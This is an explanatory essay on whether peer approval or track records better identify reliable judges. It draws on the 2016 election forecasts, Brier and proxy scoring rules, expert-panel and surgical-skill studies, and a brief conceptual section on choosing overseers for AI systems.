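# When peer approval and realized outcomes disagree about who is a reliable judge

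## What are the two ways of ranking a judge?

A judge is any person or AI model whose verdicts, labels, ratings or probabilities other people rely on. Examples include forecasters, journal referees, workers who label images, and language models that grade other models' answers. People can choose among judges by asking what other judges think of them or by waiting to see how their judgments turn out. Researchers have built numerical rankings from both kinds of evidence, and the two rankings can put the same two judges in opposite order.

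The 2016 American presidential election produced one such reversal. Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, and Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who ran the rival Princeton Election Consortium, both used opinion polls to estimate the probability that Hillary Clinton would beat Donald Trump. Silver's last forecast gave Clinton 71.4 percent and Trump 28.6, according to The Independent's *Final forecast from Nate Silver's 538 ups Clinton's chances of victory*. Wang's figure for Clinton had stood at 98 or 99 percent for some time. Most other forecasters were far more confident than Silver too. *unskewing the election* (2016), a computer science blog post from the morning of the vote, reported that the Huffington Post gave Clinton 98.2 percent and the New York Times model gave Trump 16 percent.

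Two days before the vote, Wang's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (2016) described Silver's FiveThirtyEight as a "prominent outlier" that had been criticized for its lack of certainty. As the votes came in, a statistics professor writing in HuffPost's *I'm A Stats Prof* blamed Silver's figure on "a series of basic modeling and statistical mistakes". After Trump won, BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) scored the main forecasts state by state, and FiveThirtyEight's scored best.

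The example is imperfect, partly because nobody asked the forecasters to rate one another. The only peer ranking is the one implied by published criticism, and Wang was himself one of the critics. He also picked the winner in 46 states, one more than Silver, so he would have ranked first by a plain count of correct calls. The state results were also far from fifty independent tests, because most of the state polls missed in the same direction. The episode still raises the general question of whether peer opinion or results should decide whose judgment to rely on when the two conflict.

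### Approval by peers

Peer approval is any signal about a judge that comes from other judges rather than from the facts. It covers endorsement of the judge, agreement with the judge's verdicts, and the judge's skill at predicting what peers will say.

Peer endorsement consists of ratings, votes, nominations or reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, experts at a workshop scored one another on an 11-point scale, and each expert's rating was the average of their colleagues' scores. Colleagues can give such scores without having seen any of the person's judgments, so seniority and a confident manner can influence the rating. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a danger in research that selects experts by nomination and then studies how they reason. An astrologer, they point out, can reason consistently and perhaps eloquently with no link to performance, and other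 astrologers might well nominate that person.

An organizer can measure peer agreement without asking anyone's opinion of the judge, by comparing the judge's verdicts with everyone else's. Seven other forecasts from 2016, as reported by BuzzFeed News and the election-morning blog post, gave Trump between 1.4 and 18 percent, with an average of about 9. Silver's forecast was 19 points from that average and Wang's, at 1 percent, was about 8 points from it, so Wang ranks higher on this measure. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to find skilled forecasters, calls such measures intersubjective. The usual one is a proxy score, the squared distance between a forecast and the crowd's average. Another converts each probability to a yes or a no and measures how often a forecaster's answers match those of peers. Neither requires an outcome, so an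 organizer can compute them on the day the forecasts arrive, or for questions that will never have a verifiable answer.

To measure how well judges predict their peers, the organizer also asks each judge what the others will say, such as what share of them will choose a given option, and scores that guess against their actual answers. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* calls these guesses "meta-predictions." A judge who disagrees with the others can still predict them well. If Silver had put Trump's chances at 29 percent and predicted that the other forecasters would average 9 percent, he would have scored badly on agreement but almost perfectly on prediction. A person can also know a profession's opinions thoroughly while knowing very little about its subject matter.

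### Outcomes

The plainest factual evidence about a judge is a realized outcome, a later fact that shows whether a judgment was right, such as whether an event happened. A judge's track record is their accumulated score against such facts, and it takes time to build. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the method behind the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose top scorers became known as superforecasters. It involves starting with thousands of forecasters, asking them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and picking the best 2 percent. Even a national election can be slow to settle. BuzzFeed News held back its grades until Michigan certified its result, almost three weeks after the vote.

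Known-answer items let the organizer score a judge without waiting for an outcome. The organizer mixes questions whose answers are already known in among the real ones. The judge is still scored against the facts rather than colleagues' opinions, though the answer key may be wrong. Some tests of this kind also record how confident judges are and compare that confidence with how often they are right. The organizer has to assume that skill on questions somebody could already answer carries over to questions nobody has answered yet. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore classify knowledge tests under expertise, separate from forecasting accuracy, and treat the link between the two as something to measure.

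Downstream consequences are the results of people acting on a judgment. In his post two days before the vote, Wang told readers that the presidential race was "basically settled" and that their effort would do more good in Senate and House campaigns. If volunteers took that advice, it had good or bad effects that an accuracy score would not measure. Organizations often care most about consequences, but these are the hardest of the signals to credit to a judge, because they depend on who listened, what those people did, and what else was going on. An excellent forecast has no consequences if nobody reads it, and one that many people act on may change the event it was about.

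### The Brier score

Turning a set of probabilities into a track record requires a scoring rule. The most common is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised for the United States Weather Bureau. For a question with two possible answers it is the squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

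(p − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident forecast of the wrong thing scores 1.

Silver's 28.6 percent for Trump scores (0.286 − 1)², or 0.51, and Wang's 1 percent scores 0.98. The 1 percent usually quoted against Wang is a little unfair to him, since *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) put Clinton at 93 percent under a revised assumption about polling error, which would score 0.86. Someone who knew nothing and said 50 percent would have scored 0.25 and beaten them both. If Clinton had won, Silver would have scored 0.08 and Wang close to zero.

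Published Brier scores come on two scales. Brier's formula adds the squared distances for both answers, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those on the 0-to-1 scale. Atanasov and Himmelstein follow Brier's convention. Brier's worked example shows why a score means little without a baseline. Its ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42.

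Brier worried that forecasters would say whatever the scoring rewarded instead of what they thought. A scoring rule is proper if judges can't improve their expected score by stating anything other than their real probability. It is strictly proper if stating anything else makes their expected score worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the Brier score as its first example of a strictly proper rule.

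Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30 percent chance. If she says 30 percent, she expects a squared penalty of 0.49 three times in ten and 0.09 seven times in ten, which averages 0.21. If she plays safe and says 50 percent, the average rises to 0.25. If she rounds down to zero, it rises to 0.30. Her honest forecast has the lowest average penalty because squaring penalizes large misses disproportionately more than small ones. If the penalty were instead the plain distance |p − y|, an honest 30 percent would average 0.42 and a forecast of zero would average 0.30, so the rule would reward her for exaggerating.

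In general, if the true chance of the event is q, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures the judge's own error and is zero when p equals q. The second term depends only on the event. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, proves that q(1 − q) is the lowest expected score anyone can reach, so even a judge who knows the exact odds will receive penalties.

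Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Something similar happened with forecasts of the 2016 Senate races. BuzzFeed News found that one of FiveThirtyEight's models narrowly beat the New York Times on the Brier score but lost to it on the logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily.

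### Noise and shared error

The formula also shows how the two ways of ranking go wrong. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30 percent, and Ana says 30 percent while Ben says 10. Over many such events, Ana's average score will settle near 0.21 and Ben's near 0.25, so the track record will rank Ana first. But on any single event, there is a 70 percent chance that the event doesn't happen and Ben scores better than Ana, with 0.01 to her 0.09.

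That is noise from chance in the events themselves. More questions reduce it, because luck evens out while the 0.04 gap in skill remains. But more questions take time and money, and some fields don't produce many.

We can also rank the same two people by peer agreement. If the rest of their profession says 10 percent, Ben's squared distance from the consensus is 0 and Ana's is 0.04, so Ben beats Ana by the same margin that she beats him by on outcomes. This ranking is ready the same afternoon, and it will put Ben first again on every similar question. Consulting a thousand more colleagues would change nothing if they read the same sources and make the same mistake. Averaging over many peers cancels their independent mistakes, but not the mistakes that several of them make on the same items, which statisticians call correlated errors.

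If the profession's consensus is 30 percent, however, peer agreement separates the two judges from the first day. Ana scores 0 and Ben scores 0.04, and neither score depends on the luck that affects a single result. Peer agreement therefore measures closeness to the consensus very precisely, but the measurement is only as good as the consensus, and agreement alone cannot show how good the consensus is.

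Endorsement has the same weakness, because people who share a mistake tend to think well of each other. Skill at predicting peers has it too, because that skill is still measured against what the peers believe.

Nobody can know what Trump's true chance was in 2016, but the forecasters all worked from polls, and most of the state polls underestimated him. Wang's calculation depended on one number, how far all the polls might miss in the same direction. Before the vote, he acknowledged that allowing for a miss of five percentage points would lower his forecast to about FiveThirtyEight's level, but he set the possibility aside because he could find no precedent for it. The morning after, in *Looking ahead*, Wang (2016) wrote that he had underestimated this correlated error by a factor of five and had amplified the polls' failure.

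### Oversight of AI systems

An overseer is a judge whose verdicts people use to train, approve or correct an AI system. The overseer may be a person or an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares outputs. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of using limited amounts of human oversight effectively, which addresses a shortage of attention. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", which addresses a shortage of competence. Both problems arise when an agent works quickly outside its reviewer's field.

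*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares three proposed methods. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modeling stacks learned evaluators, with human judgment at the base. Process reward models grade a solution step by step, which works best when someone can verify each step. The methods differ in where they need a trustworthy judge, but all three need one. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, none had a documented use in production at a leading AI laboratory by October 2026.

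Choosing a trusted overseer by track record is fairly simple where results are plentiful, but there is little need for one there. If a program passes or fails its tests within seconds, the developer can check the AI system's work directly. The need grows as outcomes become slower or rarer. A flaw in approved code may surface years later, and serious accidents are rare. When only one of two research plans will go ahead, no result ever shows which was better. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the problem is worst for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "dependency trap": people want AI most where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, yet they need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

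A wrong choice of judge can also affect training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats oversight as the source of the reward signal in training, so an overseer's habitual mistake can shape the trained system's behavior.

Peer approval is still quickly available in all these cases, but the peers may share errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that AI systems that monitor other AI systems are open to the same risks as the ones they watch, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists keeping oversight reliable despite systematic human errors among the open research problems. An organization can still test an overseer by planting items with known answers, but only on work that somebody has already managed to check, and it wants the overseer for the work that nobody has.

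## Do experts know which of their colleagues are right?

Someone who cannot check an expert's work still has to decide which expert to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this problem the form that philosophers still use. In his version, a novice hears two specialists contradict each other on a subject in which the novice has no opinions worth relying on, as a juror does when listening to rival expert witnesses. Goldman asks whether the novice can have good reasons to trust one specialist over the other without becoming a specialist too.

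Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the two experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' appraisals of the pair, signs of self-interest or bias, and track records. Head counts and appraisals are both forms of peer approval, and he thinks they are much the same. A profession awards credentials to trainees who have mastered its methods and accept what it regards as the basic facts, so awarding a credential is a way of agreeing with an expert in advance.

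Arguments give a novice limited help in judging experts, because much of what an expert says can be checked only by other specialists. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepts this as modest evidence of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. Self-interest is often easier to detect. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But a novice who compares two experts will not detect a bias that their whole field shares.

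Experts can also assess a colleague in a way that novices cannot. Goldman, drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, describes a scientist who compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions, then relies on the colleagues who pass this test to vouch for people she knows less well. But this makes her own opinions the standard, so if she is wrong about something, she will mark down the colleagues who are right about it.

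### When agreement counts as evidence

Goldman's main argument about head counts concerns a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him give an outsider no more reason to believe him than his word alone, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is because they all hold the same beliefs.

The reasoning uses probabilities. Suppose that Ruth, an expert, accepts 80 percent of the true claims she meets and 20 percent of the false ones. Her acceptance of a claim is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and it moves a novice who started at even odds to 80 percent. If Omar accepts the claim too, the novice should multiply that factor of four by a second ratio:

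P(Omar accepts, given that Ruth accepts and the claim is true) ÷ P(Omar accepts, given that Ruth accepts and the claim is false)

If Omar is as reliable as Ruth and reaches his view separately, the second ratio is also four. The two ratios multiply to 16, which raises the novice's confidence to 94 percent. If Omar always copies Ruth, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The same is true if he copies her 80 percent of the time, whether or not she is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Omar's agreement adds support if he is more likely to agree with Ruth when she is right than when she is wrong. If he agrees with her 90 percent of the time when she is right and 60 percent when she is wrong, the ratio is 1.5 and the novice's confidence rises to 86 percent.

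Omar can be useful in this way without avoiding Ruth. He could run his own experiment, or he could listen to her reasons, look for flaws she missed, and agree only if he finds none. The novice needs some reason to think he did one or the other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume independence until they learn otherwise, and so may simply count experts. Goldman disagreed because the same third party so often influences people in the same field. He concludes that when experts are split fairly evenly, the smaller camp can deserve more weight if its members are more reliable or think more independently.

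### Track records and two replies

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past claims without sharing the expertise, because claims can become easier to check with time. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a car owner who could not have named the right repair can tell that the car now runs. Many such problems have thousands of possible answers, so a run of lucky guesses is unlikely.

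Goldman admits that a juror cannot compile the witnesses' track records. But he argues that a few verified experts can support trust in many others, because the people they train and the colleagues they recommend probably share some of their ability. On this account, peer approval can be good evidence, provided that someone further up the chain of training and recommendation has a record of being right.

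Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replied that applying Goldman's tests requires the expertise that novices lack. Scientists constantly depend on one another, mostly for good reasons. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's work, and a biologist may accept evolutionary theory partly on trust. Distinguishing this healthy reliance from herding requires detailed knowledge of the field. Opponents of climate science can therefore accuse climatologists of groupthink and leave an outsider unsure whether the accusation is true.

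Levy finds a similar problem with track records. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In the dispute over COVID lockdowns, the experts disagreed about how to count the benefits and harms, so outsiders had no agreed results to score them against. Levy argues that disputes tend not to last where results are plain: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". He concludes that people can use Goldman's tests only to extend existing trust to new people and claims. This objection is serious in long-running public controversies, but has less force when an organizer can write a test for the experts and mark the answers.

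Huang's *Track Records* raises a different problem, using a computer simulation in which all the scientists can see one another's complete and accurate records. Each scientist tosses the same biased coin once a round and tries to estimate how often it lands heads. Some handle the evidence more erratically than others. The program scores their predictions of each toss with a version of the Brier score, and each scientist singles out the colleagues with the best average scores. When the scientists form their opinions only from their own tosses, the colleagues they single out soon tend to be the ones with the most accurate opinions.

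In a second version, the scientists also shift their opinions toward those of the colleagues they have singled out. The group becomes less accurate, and recognition becomes a much poorer guide to who is right. Early leaders are often just lucky, and their mistakes spread before their records are long enough to reveal them. By then the scientists' opinions are so similar that their scores barely differ. Accuracy improves greatly when Huang makes the scientists wait 50 rounds before listening to anyone. Recognition also works well just after the wait, but it weakens again as opinions converge. The model has one coin and six possible answers, so it can show only that the mechanism is possible. Huang also points out that finding the best scientist matters less once everybody thinks nearly the same.

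### Esteem among scientists

Huang's scientists rank one another by results, which real experts seldom have. In 2010 Mark Burgman and colleagues tested how well experts' ordinary opinions of one another match what those experts know. *Expert Status and Performance* describes the six workshops they ran in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 experts from fields such as public health, quarantine, frog biology and weed ecology.

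Participants first told the group about their training, experience and current role. Each person then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 for "no expertise" to 10 for "highly expert". The ratings were supposed to reflect how well each person would do on test questions about the workshop's subject. The test had five to ten factual questions, with answers from unpublished experiments, regulators' databases and similar sources. For each question, the experts wrote down the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and how sure they were that the truth lay in their range. They then saw one another's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again in private.

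People's ratings of themselves closely matched the average rating from their colleagues, with a correlation of 0.85 across all the workshops. The match was close even in two workshops where most participants were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. Such introductions mostly summarize careers, and the ratings correlated with years of experience, at 0.49 to 0.84 depending on the workshop. The highest figure came from one of the workshops of strangers. By Goldman's reasoning, this agreement is weak evidence that the ratings were right, since everyone in the room was drawing on the same few facts.

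The researchers measured accuracy by each person's average error, the distance between their best guesses and the true values, after rescaling the answers so that no single question dominated. A negative correlation between peer rating and error therefore means that experts whom their peers rated more highly tended to be more accurate.

| Workshop | Experts | Questions | Rating and error, first round | Rating and error, final round |
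|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2. Biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| 3. Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| 4. Public health | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| 5. Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| 6. Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

Five of the six final-round correlations between esteem and accuracy are negative, although one of these is practically zero, and none of the six is statistically significant. The average correlation, weighted by group size, is about −0.18 in both the first and final rounds. At that strength, esteem would account for about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy.

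The workshops were too small to rule out a stronger relationship. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and the risk analysts' correlation fell just short. Five to ten questions also measure a person's accuracy poorly, which pulls the correlations toward zero. If half of the variation in the scores were luck, a true correlation of −0.5 would show up as about −0.35. The researchers concluded that peer status cannot identify the accurate people and that the only way to find them is to test everyone. Their results support the milder conclusion that peer status is a weak guide but probably better than nothing.

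After discussion, the correlation among the frog biologists went from 0.19 to −0.47, because several of the most experienced people improved substantially after hearing the others. Perhaps colleagues partly respect an ability to use new information, which a private first guess would not reveal. But in the first workshop the correlation moved in the opposite direction, from −0.39 to 0.12, so this may be chance.

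The researchers also compared each group's average answer with the answers of its best-regarded member. The average did about as well or better in every group except workshop 5, where the best-regarded member was also the second most accurate and slightly beat the average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the best-regarded members because it uses their answers from before the discussion but the group's answers from after it.

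### Fame, citations and confidence

Public reputations take longer to form than impressions from a one-minute introduction, but they do not seem to predict accuracy much better. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected correlations between forecasting error and marks of expertise, where a positive number again means more error. The mark closest to peer endorsement is the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h publications with at least h citations each. Its correlation with error was 0.00 in one study and −0.15 in another, about as weak as the relationship in Burgman's workshops.

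The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how much political experts were in demand as government advisers, consultants and media guests, and found that those in more demand tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). This is only indirect evidence about peers' judgment, because editors and clients decide whom to call, and they may prefer people who sound certain. The correlation also covers only overconfidence, and experts can be wrong in other ways.

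Experts were not much better at judging themselves. In Tetlock's data, people who rated their expertise as more relevant to a question gave probabilities that matched events only slightly better (−0.09). In another study, the more confident forecasters made somewhat larger errors (0.20). Past accuracy was a much better guide than any of these, with correlations of up to 0.75 between the same people's scores on two sets of questions. The studies differ too much in design to interpret small gaps between these figures, but the gap between 0.15 and 0.75 is large.

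### Weighting experts by test results

An organizer who distrusts reputations can test the experts and give more weight to those who do better. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for this, often called the Classical Model. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) draws on 107 panels that have used it. On average, 11 experts answer 14 questions from their own field whose answers are already known, along with the questions the organizer needs help with.

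For each quantity, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. These values create four ranges, and over many questions the truth should fall in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. The expert's "statistical accuracy" is the probability that someone with sound ranges would, by chance, deviate from those proportions at least as much as the expert did. On 20 questions, someone with sound ranges should expect two true values to fall outside the outer limits. An expert with ten outside, five at each end, would score well below one in a thousand, and her answers to the real questions would count for very little. The method also gives credit for narrow ranges, which are more informative to a decision-maker than wide ones.

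Cooke reports that experts' performance persists and that weighting experts by performance works better than weighting them equally. This holds on questions that weren't used to set the weights, which is the important test because weights will always look good on the questions that produced them. In 49 panels run after 2006, the performance-weighted answers missed by 2.2 times the true value on average, and the equally weighted answers by 3.8 times.

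These averages need caution because, in Cooke's own analysis, experts occasionally miss by such large factors that the average error never stabilizes, however many forecasts are added. When each question in the same 49 panels was answered with the mean of the experts' median estimates, the average error was 1,472 times the true value. A handful of questions can produce an average that large, and might also account for much of the gap between 2.2 and 3.8.

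In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues think prior performance can be a useful guide to weighting experts. They advise against basing weights on anything else, including peer ratings, self-ratings and citation indices. They describe the debate over weighting as heated. Opponents of performance weights argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. If they are right, the weights partly reflect luck on the test. Equal weighting also needs no justification and has often done well against more elaborate schemes.

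Cooke also examined agreement among experts in the 40 panels that had at least ten experts and ten questions with known answers. The experts tended to err in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.39 between two experts' errors, so a panel of ten provided far fewer than ten independent opinions. Panels whose experts agreed more did not perform better overall.

He then asked whether the experts who agreed most with their colleagues were the accurate ones. He counted two experts as agreeing on an item if both of their ranges contained the true value or both missed it. The correlation between agreement and statistical accuracy averaged −0.08 across the panels, but this average combines two opposite patterns. The experts who agreed most were the more accurate ones in panels that were accurate as a whole, and the less accurate ones in inaccurate panels. Cooke calls this "hardly surprising",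 and it follows partly from how he defines agreement.

### Surgeons who watched each other operate

Peer judgment did much better in a study of surgeons. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) recruited 20 surgeons in Michigan who treat severe obesity. Each submitted one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a keyhole operation that reroutes food past most of the stomach. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated the technical skill in each video from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

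The researchers compared these ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for how risky each surgeon's cases were. Complications occurred in 14.5 percent of patients of the five lowest-rated surgeons and 5.2 percent of patients of the five highest-rated. The low-rated surgeons also had to operate again on 3.4 percent of their patients, compared with 1.6 percent for the high-rated, and took an average of 137 minutes per operation, compared with 98. Death rates were 0.26 percent and 0.05 percent, but deaths were so rare that this difference is based on few patients. The ratings corresponded to patients' outcomes even though each surgeon was rated on a single video, which the surgeon had chosen and which presumably did not show their worst operation.

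Practice may explain part of the result. According to *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*, surgeons with low ratings performed about 53 bypasses a year and those with high ratings about 157. Whether the raters were detecting talent or practice need not matter to a patient choosing a surgeon, but it might matter to a hospital, which could count operations much more easily than it could assemble ten raters.

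Other researchers have found similar links. *Evolution of the digital operating room* cites a 2020 study of 17 surgeons that confirmed the finding. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, includes a bowel surgery study of 171 patients. Complications occurred in 8.7 percent of patients whose surgeon's videos had passed an assessment and 25 percent of those whose surgeon's videos had failed. In a study of 61 stomach operations covered by *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology*, a low video score was associated with 6.5 times the odds of a major short-term problem, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 26. That study also addresses a different question, because the assessors scored the same operations whose results they were trying to explain, whereas Birkmeyer and colleagues used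 one operation to predict hundreds of others.

*Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that published the original study, warned that the finding might not carry over from gastric bypass, where technique is fairly standard, to other kinds of surgery. The bowel study suggests that it sometimes does. It carried over less well to sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation in which the surgeon removes much of the stomach. Varban, Thumma and colleagues repeated the video method with 25 surgeons in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (2019) and found no significant relationship between ratings and overall complications. However, the top-rated surgeons' patients were less likely to bleed (0.85 percent against 1.27) or need another operation (0.24 against 0.92). Serious complications were rare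 whoever operated, so there was little for the ratings to predict.

Surgeons' skill ratings for one operation may also be poor predictors of their results in another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with complication rates among their sleeve gastrectomy patients. The rates were 5.7 percent for the top-rated surgeons and 5.5 percent for the bottom-rated.

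### Seeing the work or seeing the résumé

The contrast may arise because experts judge colleagues well when they see their work and poorly when they see a résumé. Burgman's participants heard a career summary and gave high ratings to people with long careers. Birkmeyer's raters saw only a colleague's hands at work, with no information about the person's career.

The two studies differ in other ways that could produce the same contrast. Birkmeyer and colleagues measured results across about 500 patients per surgeon, while Burgman's team had at most ten questions per expert. Even if the raters in both studies had been equally perceptive, the surgeons' ratings would have shown a stronger relationship with results. Burgman's participants also had a harder task, because they had to guess how much a colleague knew, while the surgeons rated a skill they could see. And because the surgeons did not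 know whom they were watching, the study cannot separate the benefit of seeing the work from the benefit of not knowing whose it was.

In some of Burgman's workshops, most participants already knew one another professionally and had presumably seen some of one another's work. If that helps, their ratings should have tracked accuracy better than the strangers' ratings did. The researchers found that familiarity made no difference to their overall results, and one of the two workshops of strangers produced the second-strongest final correlation in the table. But knowing a colleague is very different from watching them do the task in question, and six noisy correlations cannot settle the matter. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would have the same raters judge the same people twice, once from their careers and once from samples of their work, and compare both sets of ratings with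 a long run of results.

The surgical evidence also suggests that seeing the work is not enough to predict results that depend on something else. The systematic review of video ratings lists a 2016 study of gastric bypass in which ratings of technique were unrelated to patients' weight loss after a year or to whether their high blood pressure cleared up. Diabetes cleared up slightly more often in patients of the lowest-rated surgeons (78.8 percent) than in those of the highest-rated (72.8 percent). A surgeon's dexterity can prevent a leak in the first days, but it probably has less influence on how a patient eats a year later.

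Raters also bring their own opinions about how to operate, as Kitcher's account would predict. Varban and colleagues found that 83 percent of the top-rated surgeons reinforced the line of staples along the stomach, and the same percentage checked the result with a camera inside the stomach. None of the bottom-rated surgeons did either. The raters may have rewarded these techniques, or skilled surgeons may simply prefer them. Rewarding the techniques makes the ratings more accurate if they help patients, but if they are only customary, the ratings partly measure conformity.

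## Can good forecasters be spotted before any result is in?

The organizer of a forecasting tournament can start evaluating people as soon as they submit forecasts, without relying on résumés or colleagues' impressions. Suppose 500 people have each assigned probabilities to 30 future events. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, say the organizer faces a "cold start problem", because past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy and nobody has a track record yet. But the average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individuals who contributed to it, so the organizer can use it as a temporary substitute for the truth and score people by how far their forecasts are from it.

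### Scoring people against the crowd

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) develops the theory of proxy scores and tests them on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The organizer averages each person's squared distance from the crowd's forecast over all the questions they answered, and the person with the lowest score ranks first. If the crowd puts an event at 25 percent, a forecast of 15 percent scores 0.01 on that question and one of 65 percent scores 0.16.

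The average can be more elaborate than a plain mean. Atanasov and Himmelstein used only the most recent 72 percent of forecasts on each question and gave more weight to people who updated often. They also pushed the result away from 50 percent, since plain averages tend to be too close to it.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho mostly used a variant, the expected Brier score, which is the score a person should expect if the crowd's probability is correct. In their example, a doctoral student gives himself a 15 percent chance of finishing his dissertation by the end of the year, and a crowd of experts gives him 25 percent. His Brier score will be 0.7225 if he finishes and 0.0225 if he doesn't. Weighting these by the crowd's 25 and 75 percent gives 0.1975, which equals his proxy score of 0.01 plus 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75). The 0.1875 is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the two versions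 rank people identically on any one question.

### Why it works, and when it fails

If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Now suppose that the crowd's average is unbiased, meaning that it is sometimes above q and sometimes below but correct on average, with a variance of v. If one person's forecast barely affects the average, their expected proxy score is

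(p − q)² + v

Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it is the same in both formulas. Proxy scores and Brier scores should therefore rank forecasters in the same order, given enough questions.

A crowd average may even measure a forecaster's skill more precisely than the outcome does. If the true chance is 30 percent, the outcome has a variance of 0.21, because it can only be 0 or 1. A crowd average that typically misses by ten percentage points has a variance of 0.01, so luck affects the score much less. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* used a simulation to show when a crowd average is a better guide to the ideal forecast than a single outcome. It also describes a study in which 894 people made forecasts and predicted what others would forecast. Crowd-based measures captured their ability more efficiently than scores against outcomes did. Witkowski,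 Atanasov and colleagues had likewise found that proxy scores compete with ordinary scores when there are few questions.

But if the crowd is off by an amount b, so that its average settles at q + b, the expected proxy score becomes

(p − q)² − 2b(p − q) + b² + v

The second term lowers the score of anyone who misses in the same direction as the crowd. Over many questions, it disappears only if the forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with the crowd's.

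Suppose an event has a true chance of 60 percent, but an outdated report has misled most of the crowd, whose average forecast is 10 percent. Forecaster A has read the report too and says 12 percent. Forecaster B says 50 percent.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Proxy score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0.0004 | 0.47 |
| B | 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

B's proxy score is 400 times as high as A's, yet A should expect a Brier score almost twice as high as B's.

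The crowd could rank these two forecasters correctly even if its own forecast was wrong. The forecaster closer to the crowd gets the better proxy score, so B ranks first whenever the crowd's forecast is above 31 percent, the midpoint between 12 and 50 percent. A crowd at 35 percent would have put B first, although its forecast would have been 25 points too low.

This also suggests that proxy scores should be better at separating poor forecasters from good ones than good ones from excellent ones. Suppose the true chance is again 60 percent and the crowd says 50. A forecaster who says 58 percent correctly outscores one who says 5 percent, because the crowd's estimate would have to fall below the midpoint between them, 31.5 percent, to reverse the order. But the forecaster who says 58 percent loses to one who says 48 percent, because the midpoint is now 53 percent and the crowd's modest 10-point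 error puts its estimate below that.

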